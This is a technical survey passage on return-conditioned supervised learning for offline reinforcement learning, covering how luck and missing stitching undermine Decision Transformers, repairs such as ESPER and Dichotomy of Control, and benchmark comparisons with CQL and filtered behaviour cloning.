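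Russo describes a way to label trajectories that keeps the original objective. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return, so a return of 0.7 becomes a success 70% of the time. A policy's chance of success then equals its expected rescaled return, so conditioning on these labels cannot lower the expected return.

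A more common choice is to count every trajectory above a threshold return as a success. The table shows the result of one exact round of this conditioning in the two-door game with the coin-tossing player, where returns of 1, 3, 0 and 8 are equally likely.

| What counts as success | Chance of taking the right door | Average coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1/2 | 3.0 |
| Return of at least 1 | 1/3 | 4.0 |
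| Return of at least 3 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| Random label with probability return/8 | 2/3 | 6.2 |
| Return of 8 | 1 | 8.0 |

The highest threshold finds the best play in one round, while the labels that keep the objective improve play but don't reach the best. The lowest threshold, 1, makes the choice of door worse. Going left and then choosing by coin toss averages 2 coins, compared with 4 for going right. But going left always earns at least 1 coin and going right does so only half the time, so this threshold favours the left door. The average still rises, because the model always opens the right chest in the cellar.

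For thresholds and other stand-ins for the real objective, Russo derives an exact formula. In each state,

$$\frac{\text{gain with the stand-in}}{\text{gain with the faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Both gains are average advantages under the real objective. Ĩ is the action-influence of the stand-in, and the correlation is between the actions' real advantages and their advantages under the stand-in. In the hall, the faithful labels have an influence of 1/9. A threshold of 8 has an influence of 1 and a correlation of 1, so its gain is three times that of the faithful labels. A threshold of 1 also has an influence of 1/9 but a correlation of −1, so it loses as much as the faithful labels gain.

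The two-door game has no randomness, so its highest threshold is safe. Russo's own example is a bandit with 100 arms and random rewards between 0 and 1. One special arm averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5, with rewards clustered near 0 and 1. The behaviour policy pulls every arm equally often. Faithful conditioning raises the special arm's probability only from 1% to about 1.8%. Moderately high thresholds do much better, because the special arm almost always clears them and the others usually do not.

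Raising the threshold past a certain point shrinks the gain and then turns it into a loss. The special arm gives a reward above 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical other arm, whose rewards follow a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5 (the middle of Russo's range). But the special arm exceeds 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the typical arm. At such a threshold, success mostly identifies arms with extreme rewards, so the model learns to copy lucky pulls. Conditioning on a threshold thus replaces the expected return with the chance of an exceptional return, and the two objectives can favour different actions.

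Štrupl et al. (2021) give a counterexample to an earlier claim that replacing the reward with an increasing function of it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Transforming rewards can therefore change what a method of this family optimizes, even if their order stays the same.

### How other methods move away from the data

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's parameters in the direction that raises expected return fastest, and they normally need fresh episodes after every adjustment. Russo shows that the first training step on successful episodes from the current policy points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method. If the agent gathers new episodes after every step, the two methods are the same apart from step size. If it takes many steps on the same episodes, it moves towards π₊ for the policy that collected them. This reuses data, which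 can be hard to collect, but limits the goal to one round of improvement.

Trust-region methods such as TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) maximize the same first-order improvement L but limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the chi-squared distance. TRPO uses the direction of this divergence that becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action the old policy takes. For example, if the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the new policy must keep all three under TRPO's limit. A chi-squared limit can allow the new policy to always take the first action, because that policy's chi-squared distance from the old one is only about 1.04.

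Other methods limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes new actions more than dropped ones. This is closer to conditioning, but looser than a chi-squared limit. If the old policy chose an action once in 10,000 times and the limit is 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler version allows the new policy to choose it up to about 2.3% of the time, while the chi-squared version allows about 0.33%. The relative difference grows as the action gets rarer.

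Value-based methods look for the action with the highest Q. In the bandit, such a method would learn from enough data that arm 2 is better and pull it every time, which closes the whole gap at once. But when the recordings rarely or never contain an action, the network has to extrapolate its value, and searching for the highest value tends to find actions that the network overestimates. Offline versions therefore add a penalty for leaving the data. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that results are highly sensitive to the strength of this penalty, and that finding a good value can take many training runs.

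Frans and colleagues propose a way to move further than exact conditioning without retraining. Their policy is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(\text{success} \mid s, a)^w$$

With w = 0 this is behaviour cloning, and with w = 1 it is exact conditioning. A larger w more strongly favours actions that are more likely to succeed. In a bandit, w = 230 has the same effect as 230 rounds of conditioning, because the success rates of the arms never change. In a task with several steps the two differ, because repeated rounds also account for the policy's improvement at later steps. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero for every w.

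A generative model samples from this policy by turning random noise into an action in small steps. One network learns to do this both with and without the success label. At each step, the program multiplies the difference between the two predictions by w, so the user can change w after training.

Experiments on 24 simulated goal-reaching tasks compared w = 3 with w = 1. With w = 3, success rose from 4% to 30% in a very large maze, and from 13% to 37% in a task where a robot moves a cube using camera images. In a maze with teleporters, success went from 46% to 41%, a difference within the variation between runs. In separate experiments with learned value estimates, performance rose with w up to a point and then collapsed. The proof that larger weights are safe assumes exact sampling and exact advantages, which a trained network does not provide.

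## Why can asking for more make the result worse?

A request can backfire even when the requested return appears many times in the data. Suppose a player chooses between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. In 1,000 recordings the player took each action half the time:

| Action | Return 0 | Return 5 | Return 10 | Average |
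|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| gamble | 450 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

Plain imitation, trained without return labels, averages 3. A request for 5 matches only safe recordings, so the model plays safe and earns 5. A request for 10 matches 50 recordings, all of them gambles that won, so the model gambles every time and averages 1, which is worse than plain imitation.

### Luck in the labels

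Choosing recordings labelled 10 selects for both the player's choice and the luck that followed, but the model can reproduce only the choice. The gamble wins in every recording labelled 10 but only one time in ten in real play. Even a million recordings would not change these proportions. Russo's theorem still holds, because it concerns only the chance of the requested event, and the chance of scoring 10 does rise from 5% to 10%.

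A modest request can also go wrong. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. The recorded player took each action a third of the time. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A request for 1, the best average any policy can reach, matches all the safe recordings and half of those for this gamble. The model therefore takes this gamble one time in three and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ −0.17.

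Sometimes no request produces the best available result. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. In one instance of its formula, the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad action 10%, but the recorded player took the good action only 10% of the time. In 1,000 recordings, each action has 90 successes, so a model asked for success picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. This is better than the 18% from plain imitation, but always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. The only other possible request is for failure, which gives a worse result.

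Repeating the process doesn't remove the problem. In their 2022 paper on upside-down reinforcement learning, Štrupl and colleagues use a one-move game with two goals, A and B. Action a leads to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to B, and action b does the reverse. The agent receives each goal half the time. Suppose it starts with the best possible policy, taking a for goal A and b for goal B, which succeeds 60% of the time.

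The algorithm now relabels each episode with the place the agent reached and trains on the result. The agent took each action equally often overall, so of the episodes that ended at A, 60% began with a and 40% with b. The new policy therefore takes a for goal A only 60% of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Later rounds leave the policy unchanged, because the overall mix of actions stays even. One round of training, even on unlimited data, has turned an optimal policy into one that is only slightly better than random, which would succeed with probability 0.5.

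The loss depends on how random the game is. If each action leads to its usual place with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability p and the trained policy with probability p² + (1 − p)². The loss peaks at 0.125 when p = 0.75, and at p = 0.99 it is less than 0.01. This fits the later convergence result from the same line of work, which shows that a little randomness reduces performance only slightly.

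### Three conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- **Near-deterministic dynamics.** In every state, each action has one usual reward and one usual next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state may be random.
- **Coverage of the target.** From every starting state, the recorded player achieved exactly the target return with probability at least α.
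- **A consistent target.** After each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received, as in the subtraction loop of the Decision Transformer.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{target} - \text{average return obtained} \;\le\; \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01 the bound is 10.2 points, which is more than the maximum and so guarantees nothing. If the dynamics are deterministic, ε is 0 and asking for the best achievable return produces the best policy, as long as that return has some probability in the data.

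The ratio ε/α explains why a little randomness can do great damage. Consider a game with a single action that gives a return of 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0. The game is almost deterministic, but asking for a return of 1 yields only 0.001 on average. Because that return occurs only by luck, ε and the coverage α are both 0.001, and ε/α is 1. The ratio stays at 1 however small the probability is, so the bound guarantees nothing for a request that only luck can fulfil.

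Poor coverage can make the result worse even when the environment has no randomness. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the player first picks a good or a bad branch. The good branch has an action that gives a reward of 1 each time, but the recorded player takes it with probability 0.1. The bad branch has an action that gives a reward of 0.5, and the player takes it with probability 0.5. A total of 3 requires three rewards on the good branch, which have probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the bad branch, which have probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. Conditioning on a total of 3 therefore favours the bad branch by about 16 to 1.

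The same happens for every whole total below H/2. Only totals above H/2 are impossible on the bad branch, and the recorded player achieves such a total with probability at most about 10^(−H/2). In a game of 20 steps, that is at most about one recording in ten billion. A method that learns the value of single steps only needs a dataset that contains each step often enough, and in this game a modest dataset would be sufficient.

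Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the error from finite data. The bound is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so a target that is ten times rarer needs 10,000 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee. They leave open whether the fourth root is the true rate. The bound also does not account for a network generalizing from common returns to rare ones, which one would hope for in practice.

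To test this, they simulated a point moving on a plane with a goal region in the centre. The data were 100 trajectories of 400 steps from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. The movements were the same in all three versions of the task, and only the rewards differed:

- With a dense reward, which fell off gradually with distance from the goal, the return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method.
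- With a sparse reward of 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, they struggled.
- With a "ring of fire", a band around the goal that cost 1 point per step, they never learned to get a positive return. A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring than in the goal, so the data contained few or no trajectories with a positive total.

The networks thus generalized across returns only when the labels carried information about where the goal was. Return conditioning can overtake value-based methods when the data cover states poorly. On a benchmark pen-handling task, it could beat them with only 25 human demonstrations, but they caught up when the dataset had 5,000 expert trajectories.

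Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples concern randomness and coverage, and none of them isolates the effect of an inconsistent target. An inconsistent target may match no recording, as happens in the two-door game when the target stays fixed. It can also help, as it did in the shortest-path example, where each node got a new target.

### Labels that leave luck out

Conditioning only on what the agent controls fixes the problem of luck. In the opening example, this could mean labeling each recording with the average return of its action instead of the return it received. All 500 gambles would then be labeled 1, whether they won or lost, and the safe recordings would be labeled 5. Asking for 5, the highest label, would lead to the safe action.

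Paster and colleagues prove that a model that has learned its data perfectly will reliably achieve a goal if and only if selecting the recordings with that goal leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. The label 10 fails this test because the gamble has a 10% chance of winning, but it wins in 100% of the recordings with that label. The label "average of 1" passes because wins still make up 10% of the recordings that carry it.

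In a long game nobody can list the policies in advance and average over each, so their method, ESPER, learns to group similar trajectories:

1. One network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a group. It trains against a second network, which tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the group. The first network loses points whenever the group improves that prediction, so it learns to leave out what chance decided. Putting everything in one group would satisfy this rule, so the group must also help a third network predict the player's actions.
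2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned model trains as usual, with these averages as labels.

Their theorem holds only for a model with a memory of the whole episode. An earlier draft stated the theorem more broadly, until Yang and colleagues, whose fix is described below, found a counterexample. In practice, ESPER also worked well without a memory.

Paster and colleagues built three tests because the usual benchmarks, Atari games and simulated robots, are almost deterministic, so the problem doesn't show up in them. The first was the gambling game above. The second was Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except that, 20% of the time, it fails to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one that only stacks pieces in that column. A win by either player is labeled 1.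 The third was a short version of 2048, a puzzle where tiles appear in random places, with a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile.

The table gives average returns over three training runs, at the best target for each method. The maximum score in every game is 1. CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) is a value-based method that lowers its estimates for actions absent from the data.

| Game | Return-conditioned transformer | Return-conditioned simple network | CQL | ESPER with a transformer |
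|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the transformer is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues report elsewhere in the same paper that return conditioning scored no more than 0.2 in this game, a win rate of about 60%. That is closer to the simple network's 0.24. ESPER scores higher whichever figure is right.

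In the game 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as expected if the labels are the problem. ESPER's results moved closer to the requested return as the data grew. This return alignment matters to a user who cannot do trial runs. But ESPER depends on a decent model of how the environment changes, its two opposed networks are sensitive to training settings, and different runs can find different groups.

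Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that average returns are still too coarse a label. Two very different behaviours can have the same average, and a model with that label blends them. Their method keeps the group itself as the label, in the form of a list of numbers z that summarizes the next 20 steps. The training requires that z carry no information about any reward or next state beyond what the history and the action already give. In symbols, the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another, must be zero:

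$$\text{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

Earlier methods limited the total amount of information in z. Yang and colleagues point out that this cannot separate choices from luck, because a tight limit also removes information about the player's actions and a loose one keeps information about luck.

At use time, the program draws many candidate values of z instead of taking a target return from the user. A second network estimates the average return for each candidate, and the policy receives the one with the highest estimate. In the opening example, the candidates are in effect "safe", with an average return of 5, and "gamble", with an average return of 1. If the data match the environment and training is perfect, the estimate for any z in the data equals the average return the policy achieves with it.

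Their first test was the game in which no request works, with 1,000 recordings. They lowered the good action's success rate from 90% to 50% and raised the player's rate of choosing it from 10% to 50% to match. Return conditioning and cloning only the successes both took each action half the time at every setting. The new method came close to the best possible result throughout.

In the second test, FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and sometimes slides to one side of the direction it chose. The data were 100 trajectories from a trained agent, with some actions replaced by random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer did about as well as the new method. With 50%, the new method did better at every level of slipperiness, and with 70% the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation. In poorer data, more of the successes are due to luck, so the labels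 are more misleading. The new method also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their movements, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. Limiting the total information also generally helped on the robot tasks, but it failed on one of them when the limit was badly tuned.

### Joining two half-good trajectories

Neither repair gives the model the ability to stitch, and Yang and colleagues list this among the shortcomings of theirs. The difficulty arises without any randomness. Here is a small game adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with three kinds of recording:

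```
start → crossroads → swamp       return 0
start → dead end                 return 0
hill  → crossroads → treasure    return 1
```

A player at the start should go to the crossroads and then to the treasure. Every step of that route is in the data, but no single recording contains all of it. Both roads from the start are labelled 0 because no player who began there found the treasure. The data contains returns of 1, but none from the start, so a request for 1 there matches no training example. A request for 0 leads to the crossroads half the time, but the target is still 0 there because no reward has come in, so the model goes into the swamp.

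If the target were raised to 1 at the crossroads, a model that sees only the current state would go to the treasure, though it would still take the dead end half the time. A Decision Transformer also sees where it came from, which makes things worse here because everyone in its data who came from the start went on to the swamp.

Value-based methods solve the game by working backwards. The treasure is worth 1, so the crossroads is also worth 1. The road from the start to the crossroads is therefore worth 1, and the road to the dead end is worth 0. This backward calculation, called *dynamic programming*, passes information between trajectories wherever they share a state, while a return-to-go describes only the trajectory it came from.

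Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether neural networks overcome this by generalizing. On their plane with a wall, one set of recordings led up from the start without reaching the goal, and another led from the left side to the goal. The simple network of Emmons and colleagues did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it always continued upwards, like the recordings from the start. When a third set of recordings led from the start to the right, away from the useful path, the simple network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual recorded movements until it reached a place where the label pointed to the goal.

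Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, prove that the obstacle is missing information, so a better network cannot remove it. Their proof uses two games that produce the same labelled steps, and a pair of levers can show how that is possible. A player pulls a left or right lever in room 1, then in room 2. In both games the right lever in room 2 pays 1 and the left one pays nothing. In game A the left lever in room 1 pays 1, and in game B the right one does. Each game has two recordings:

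| Game | Levers pulled | Rewards | Labels in rooms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A | right, right | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | left, right | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B | right, left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

A model that sees one step at a time learns from triples of room, label and lever, and the same four triples occur in both games. In room 1, label 1 appears with both the left and right levers. In room 2, label 0 appears with the left lever and label 1 with the right. The best total is 2 in both games, but reaching it requires pulling the left lever first in game A and the right lever first in game B. However the model chooses in room 1, it pulls the wrong lever there at least half the time in one of the games, and averages at most 1.5 in that game.

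The Decision Transformer sees a history, so it can recover the rewards by comparing successive labels. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat it separately, and they show that it also falls short of the best return in some deterministic games, however long its history is. Their proof assumes that the model mixes the behaviours in its data when given an unfamiliar input. This is an assumption about how networks generalize, and it might not always hold.

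### Repairs for stitching

Zhou and colleagues fix this by generating the missing trajectories. They train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the recorded player. Together the networks generate imaginary episodes, and only those whose predicted total exceeds the best return in the data are kept. A return-conditioned model then trains on these. In lever game A, the imitator pulls each lever half the time, so a quarter of the imaginary episodes are "left, right" with a total of 2. Both recordings have a total of 1, so only these episodes are kept, and the final model learns to earn 2.

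They tested this in a maze where half of the recorded trajectories took a long detour to the goal and the other half went only to a point on the short route. The best recorded return was 71.8. Over four training runs, the repaired method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for the Decision Transformer and 54.0 for cloning the best 10% of trajectories. MOPO, the strongest value-based competitor, averaged 77.9, but its standard deviation between runs was 41.9, compared with 7.1 for the repaired method.

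Three tasks with a simulated robot arm required two phases, such as opening a drawer and then taking out an object. No recording contained both phases. The table gives the share of successful episodes:

| Task | Repaired method | CQL | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a tray | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Take an object from a closed drawer | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 |
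| Take an object from a blocked drawer | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.61 |

Plain imitation beat the Decision Transformer on every task, even though the Decision Transformer also had information about returns. The comparison isn't clean, because the imitation policy used a different and more expressive type of network. It also shows that good imitation alone could achieve much of the repaired method's success on the drawer tasks. On the blocked drawer, the repaired method's gain over imitation was 0.07, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.02. In a game with random outcomes, keeping only the highest imagined returns would also favour lucky episodes, and Zhou and colleagues leave such environments as an open problem.

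Value-based methods already stitch, but Zhou and colleagues argue that return conditioning is still worth repairing because it can work with a smaller network. Value-based methods improve their estimates in repeated updates, and the network must be able to represent the result of every update, a requirement known as *Bellman completeness*. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of games in which a return-conditioned network needs only a fixed number of units to represent the best policy, while a value network of the same type needs a number proportional to the number of states. The advantage holds only if the data include expert trajectories.

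*ACT*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, instead uses value estimates in the labels. It first uses dynamic programming to learn the values of states and actions from single recorded steps, then labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage. A transformer trains on these labels, and another network predicts the highest advantage available in each state, which becomes the request.

The method addresses both luck and stitching. In the opening example, if the value of the state is the player's average of 3, the safe action has an advantage of 2 and the gamble has an advantage of −2, whether it won or lost. If the advantage were computed from the recorded return, a winning gamble would get 10 − 3 = 7. For stitching, Gao and colleagues use a training loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which moves a state's value from the player's average towards the best recorded action.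 The crossroads is then worth close to 1, so the road that leads there gets a higher label than the dead end.

Two other methods make smaller changes. The Q-learning Decision Transformer replaces a return-to-go with a value estimate wherever the estimate is higher, which would raise the label on the road to the crossroads from 0 towards 1. The Elastic Decision Transformer keeps the original labels but shortens the history during play, so that the model can ignore a bad start.

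Gao and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed earlier sequence models and matched leading value-based methods, including in tests with random dynamics. But its labels depend on accurate value estimates, and learning values from single steps often fails when rewards are rare. For such tasks they offer a second type of label, which mixes in the rewards that actually followed. A setting controls the mixture, and at one extreme the label ranks actions just as the recorded return-to-go does, so luck affects the labels again.

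## How well do return-conditioned models perform on benchmarks?

Standard benchmarks involve little luck, so they are easier for return-conditioned models than the games in the previous section, which researchers built to expose weaknesses. On these benchmarks, the Decision Transformer does much better than plain imitation when the recordings mix good and bad play. But a much simpler method, which discards the bad recordings and imitates the rest, often does just as well.

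### Normalized scores

Raw points cannot be averaged across games, because a professional player scores about 15 in Pong and about 42,000 in Seaquest. Benchmarks therefore rescale every score:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{reference} - \text{random}}$$

Here "random" is the score of random play, and "reference" is the score of a professional gamer for Atari or an expert policy for the simulated robots. In Breakout, random play earns 2 points and the gamer earns 30, so a raw score of 76.9 becomes 100 × 74.9/28, or about 267.

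Normalization gives a raw point more weight in some games than in others. Five extra raw points add about 18 normalized points in Breakout but only about 0.01 in Seaquest. An average over a few games can therefore depend mostly on the games in which the reference player was weak.

### What the original paper found

Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the Decision Transformer on 500,000 of the 50 million Atari steps that a value-based agent played while learning. They compared it with CQL, a value-based method, and with a transformer of the same design without return labels.

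| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues called this competitive with CQL in three of the four games. The average over the four games is 98 for the Decision Transformer and 107 for CQL. They trained each model three times, and the results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 97.5 in Breakout. The Decision Transformer's lead over plain imitation was not much larger than the spread between runs in any game.

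The robot tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker) earn reward mainly for moving forward. Each robot has three sets of recordings:

- **Medium:** 1 million steps from a half-trained policy that scores about a third as much as an expert.
- **Medium-replay:** everything an agent did while it was learning to reach that level.
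- **Medium-expert:** the medium recordings plus 1 million steps from an expert.

The table shows the average over the three robots. Its last column comes from Emmons and colleagues, who ran CQL again.

| Recordings | Decision Transformer | Plain imitation | CQL, as first reported | CQL, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 62.0 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 77.1 |
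| Medium-expert | 100.8 | 58.7 | 90.7 | 99.1 |

The return label does not raise the score on the medium recordings. A single policy produced all of them, so they differ little in quality and the label does little to distinguish them. This fits Russo's theorem that the gain from conditioning depends on how much the success rates of the recorded actions vary. On the other two sets, which mix weak and strong play, the label raises the score by about 40 points.

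The comparison with CQL has not held up as well. Chen and colleagues copied CQL's scores from the paper that introduced it. Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on a corrected version of the recordings because they considered scores from the older version no longer comparable. In these runs, CQL averaged 80.6 over all nine datasets, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

The Decision Transformer did far better than CQL in Key-to-Door, where an agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward two rooms later. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when trained on 10,000 random trajectories and 71.8% when trained on 1,000, while CQL succeeded 13.3% and 13.1% of the time. CQL has to pass the reward backwards one step at a time, through an empty room where the agent's actions don't affect the reward. The Decision Transformer's return label connects the key to the reward directly, because every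 step of a successful trajectory has the label 1.

### Cloning only the best recordings

Filtering did as well as the label in Key-to-Door, and Chen and colleagues tried the same control on their other benchmarks. They ranked the recordings by return, kept the top X%, and cloned them without using the labels, a method they call percentile behaviour cloning.

On the medium and medium-replay datasets for the three robots and a simulated reaching arm, cloning the top 10% of the data by return gave an average score of 56.7. Cloning the top 25% gave 52.7, the top 40% gave 49.4, and the whole dataset gave 39.5. Chen and colleagues report an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, though their eight individual scores average 54.9. On these tasks, conditioning on return worked about as well as cloning only the top 10%.

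The small Atari datasets gave a very different result:

| Game | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | Everything | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

In every game, cloning the top 10% did worse than cloning everything. The top 10% contains only about 50,000 steps, from which the network has to learn both to interpret the screen and to play well. It can probably learn to interpret the screen from poor play too. Chen and colleagues conclude that when data is scarce, the Decision Transformer benefits from training on all the trajectories, including those unlike the ones the user will ask for.

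Return conditioning may improve on plain imitation in two ways. It selects good recordings, which a filter does just as well, and it learns about the game from bad recordings without copying their mistakes, which a filter cannot do. The robot tasks show almost none of the second effect, perhaps because their states are short lists of numbers that a network can learn to read from a few good recordings.

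Chen and colleagues considered percentile cloning useful for understanding the Decision Transformer but unrealistic as a method, since finding the best percentage of top-return data to clone takes trial runs. The Decision Transformer has the same drawback, because choosing its target return also takes trial runs.

### Does the transformer matter?

Emmons and colleagues compared their simple network, which has no memory, with other methods on twelve robot datasets, the nine above plus three sets of random play:

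| Method | Average over 12 datasets | Random play only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 39.6 | 2.9 |
| Simple return-conditioned network | 54.7 | 3.8 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 56.2 | 2.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 3.9 |
| CQL | 63.0 | 10.1 |

The simple network scores within about two points of the transformer, and the filter scores between them, so the transformer is not the source of the gain on these tasks. Atari is different, because the Decision Transformer needed its history there.

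All the imitation methods fail when trained on random play in the robot locomotion tasks. A robot that moves its joints at random almost never runs, so the data contains no good trajectory to imitate. A value-based method can still learn from single useful steps, and on HalfCheetah CQL scored 18.6 while the Decision Transformer scored 2.2. Random data is enough for imitation in Key-to-Door, where about 310 of 10,000 random trajectories succeed.

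In some tasks, return labels did worse than filtering the training data. In AntMaze, another part of D4RL, a four-legged robot walks through a maze for a reward at the exit. Across six datasets, cloning only the successful trajectories averaged 41.4, compared with 25.6 for the simple network with return labels and 19.8 for the Decision Transformer. The labels contained the same information as the filter, so the models evidently did not learn to use it fully. Labelling the trajectories with a location in the maze instead of a return raised the simple network's average to 53.5. Emmons and colleagues speculate that locations help the network generalize across space.

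The gap was even larger in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm does chores such as opening a microwave. Models conditioned on return labels scored 1.0 on average and those conditioned on goal labels scored 54.0, while plain imitation of the human demonstrations scored 51.5. Conditioning on a badly chosen label can therefore do much worse than plain imitation.

### When it beats value-based learning

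Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and plain imitation while varying one property of the data at a time. The most striking result came when they moved all of each trajectory's reward to its last step in the nine robot datasets, leaving the states and actions unchanged.

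| Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Only at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |

When the reward was delayed, CQL lost half of its score, while the Decision Transformer lost about one point. CQL has to propagate a late reward back through many steps, as it does across the empty room in Key-to-Door. Delaying the reward doesn't change the return-to-go at the start of the trajectory, because the total reward stays the same.

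The Decision Transformer also had a large lead on robot-arm tasks when trained on recordings of partly trained agents. With rewards at every step, it succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, compared with 57.2% for plain imitation and 35.2% for CQL. Bhargava and colleagues gave the transformer only the current step in these tasks, so its lead did not come from using earlier steps.

They also sorted the robot trajectories by return and trained on growing shares of the data, starting with the best. CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Past that point, adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. The practical benefit of the return label is that a user can include bad data without much risk.

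Bhargava and colleagues recommend CQL when the environment is very random and the data is poor, and the Decision Transformer when rewards are rare. They prefer the Decision Transformer or plain imitation to CQL when tasks are long or the data comes from human demonstrators.

These experiments did not include filtered behavior cloning, which imitates only the best trajectories, among the main competitors. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added it in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, using the same setup with rewards given only at the end. For each robot dataset, they trained a small network to imitate the top 10% of trajectories. It averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On two of the robot-arm tasks, where they kept only the successful trajectories, filtered cloning succeeded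 in 89% of episodes and the Decision Transformer in 86%. The small network had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

The robot result is closer to a tie than to a win for the filter. One dataset, Hopper medium-replay, accounts for 22 points of the filter's total lead of about 25. On the other eight datasets, the two methods' average scores differ by less than half a point. A tie still supports Omori and colleagues' argument, because the filter is simpler and needs less compute, and they used the same 10% cutoff for every robot.

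They also explain why a tie is expected. If the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of a trajectory, so it only distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. If the state also contains everything that matters for the next action, the transformer's history adds nothing, and the model ends up close to a network that clones the good trajectories.

However, one of their results suggests that the Decision Transformer does learn something from the poor trajectories. Training it on only the filtered trajectories lowered its robot average from 75.4 to 72.9, though this difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

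### One model for 41 games

Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for training on data from all skill levels. Their single transformer, with 200 million parameters, learned 41 Atari games from 100 million recorded steps per game, which cover a value-based agent's whole progress from beginner to expert. The model chooses its own high target return at each step.

The reported results are interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the game scores and average the rest, so that a game like Breakout doesn't dominate. On a scale where a human player scores 100%, the data averaged 101% and the model reached 126%.

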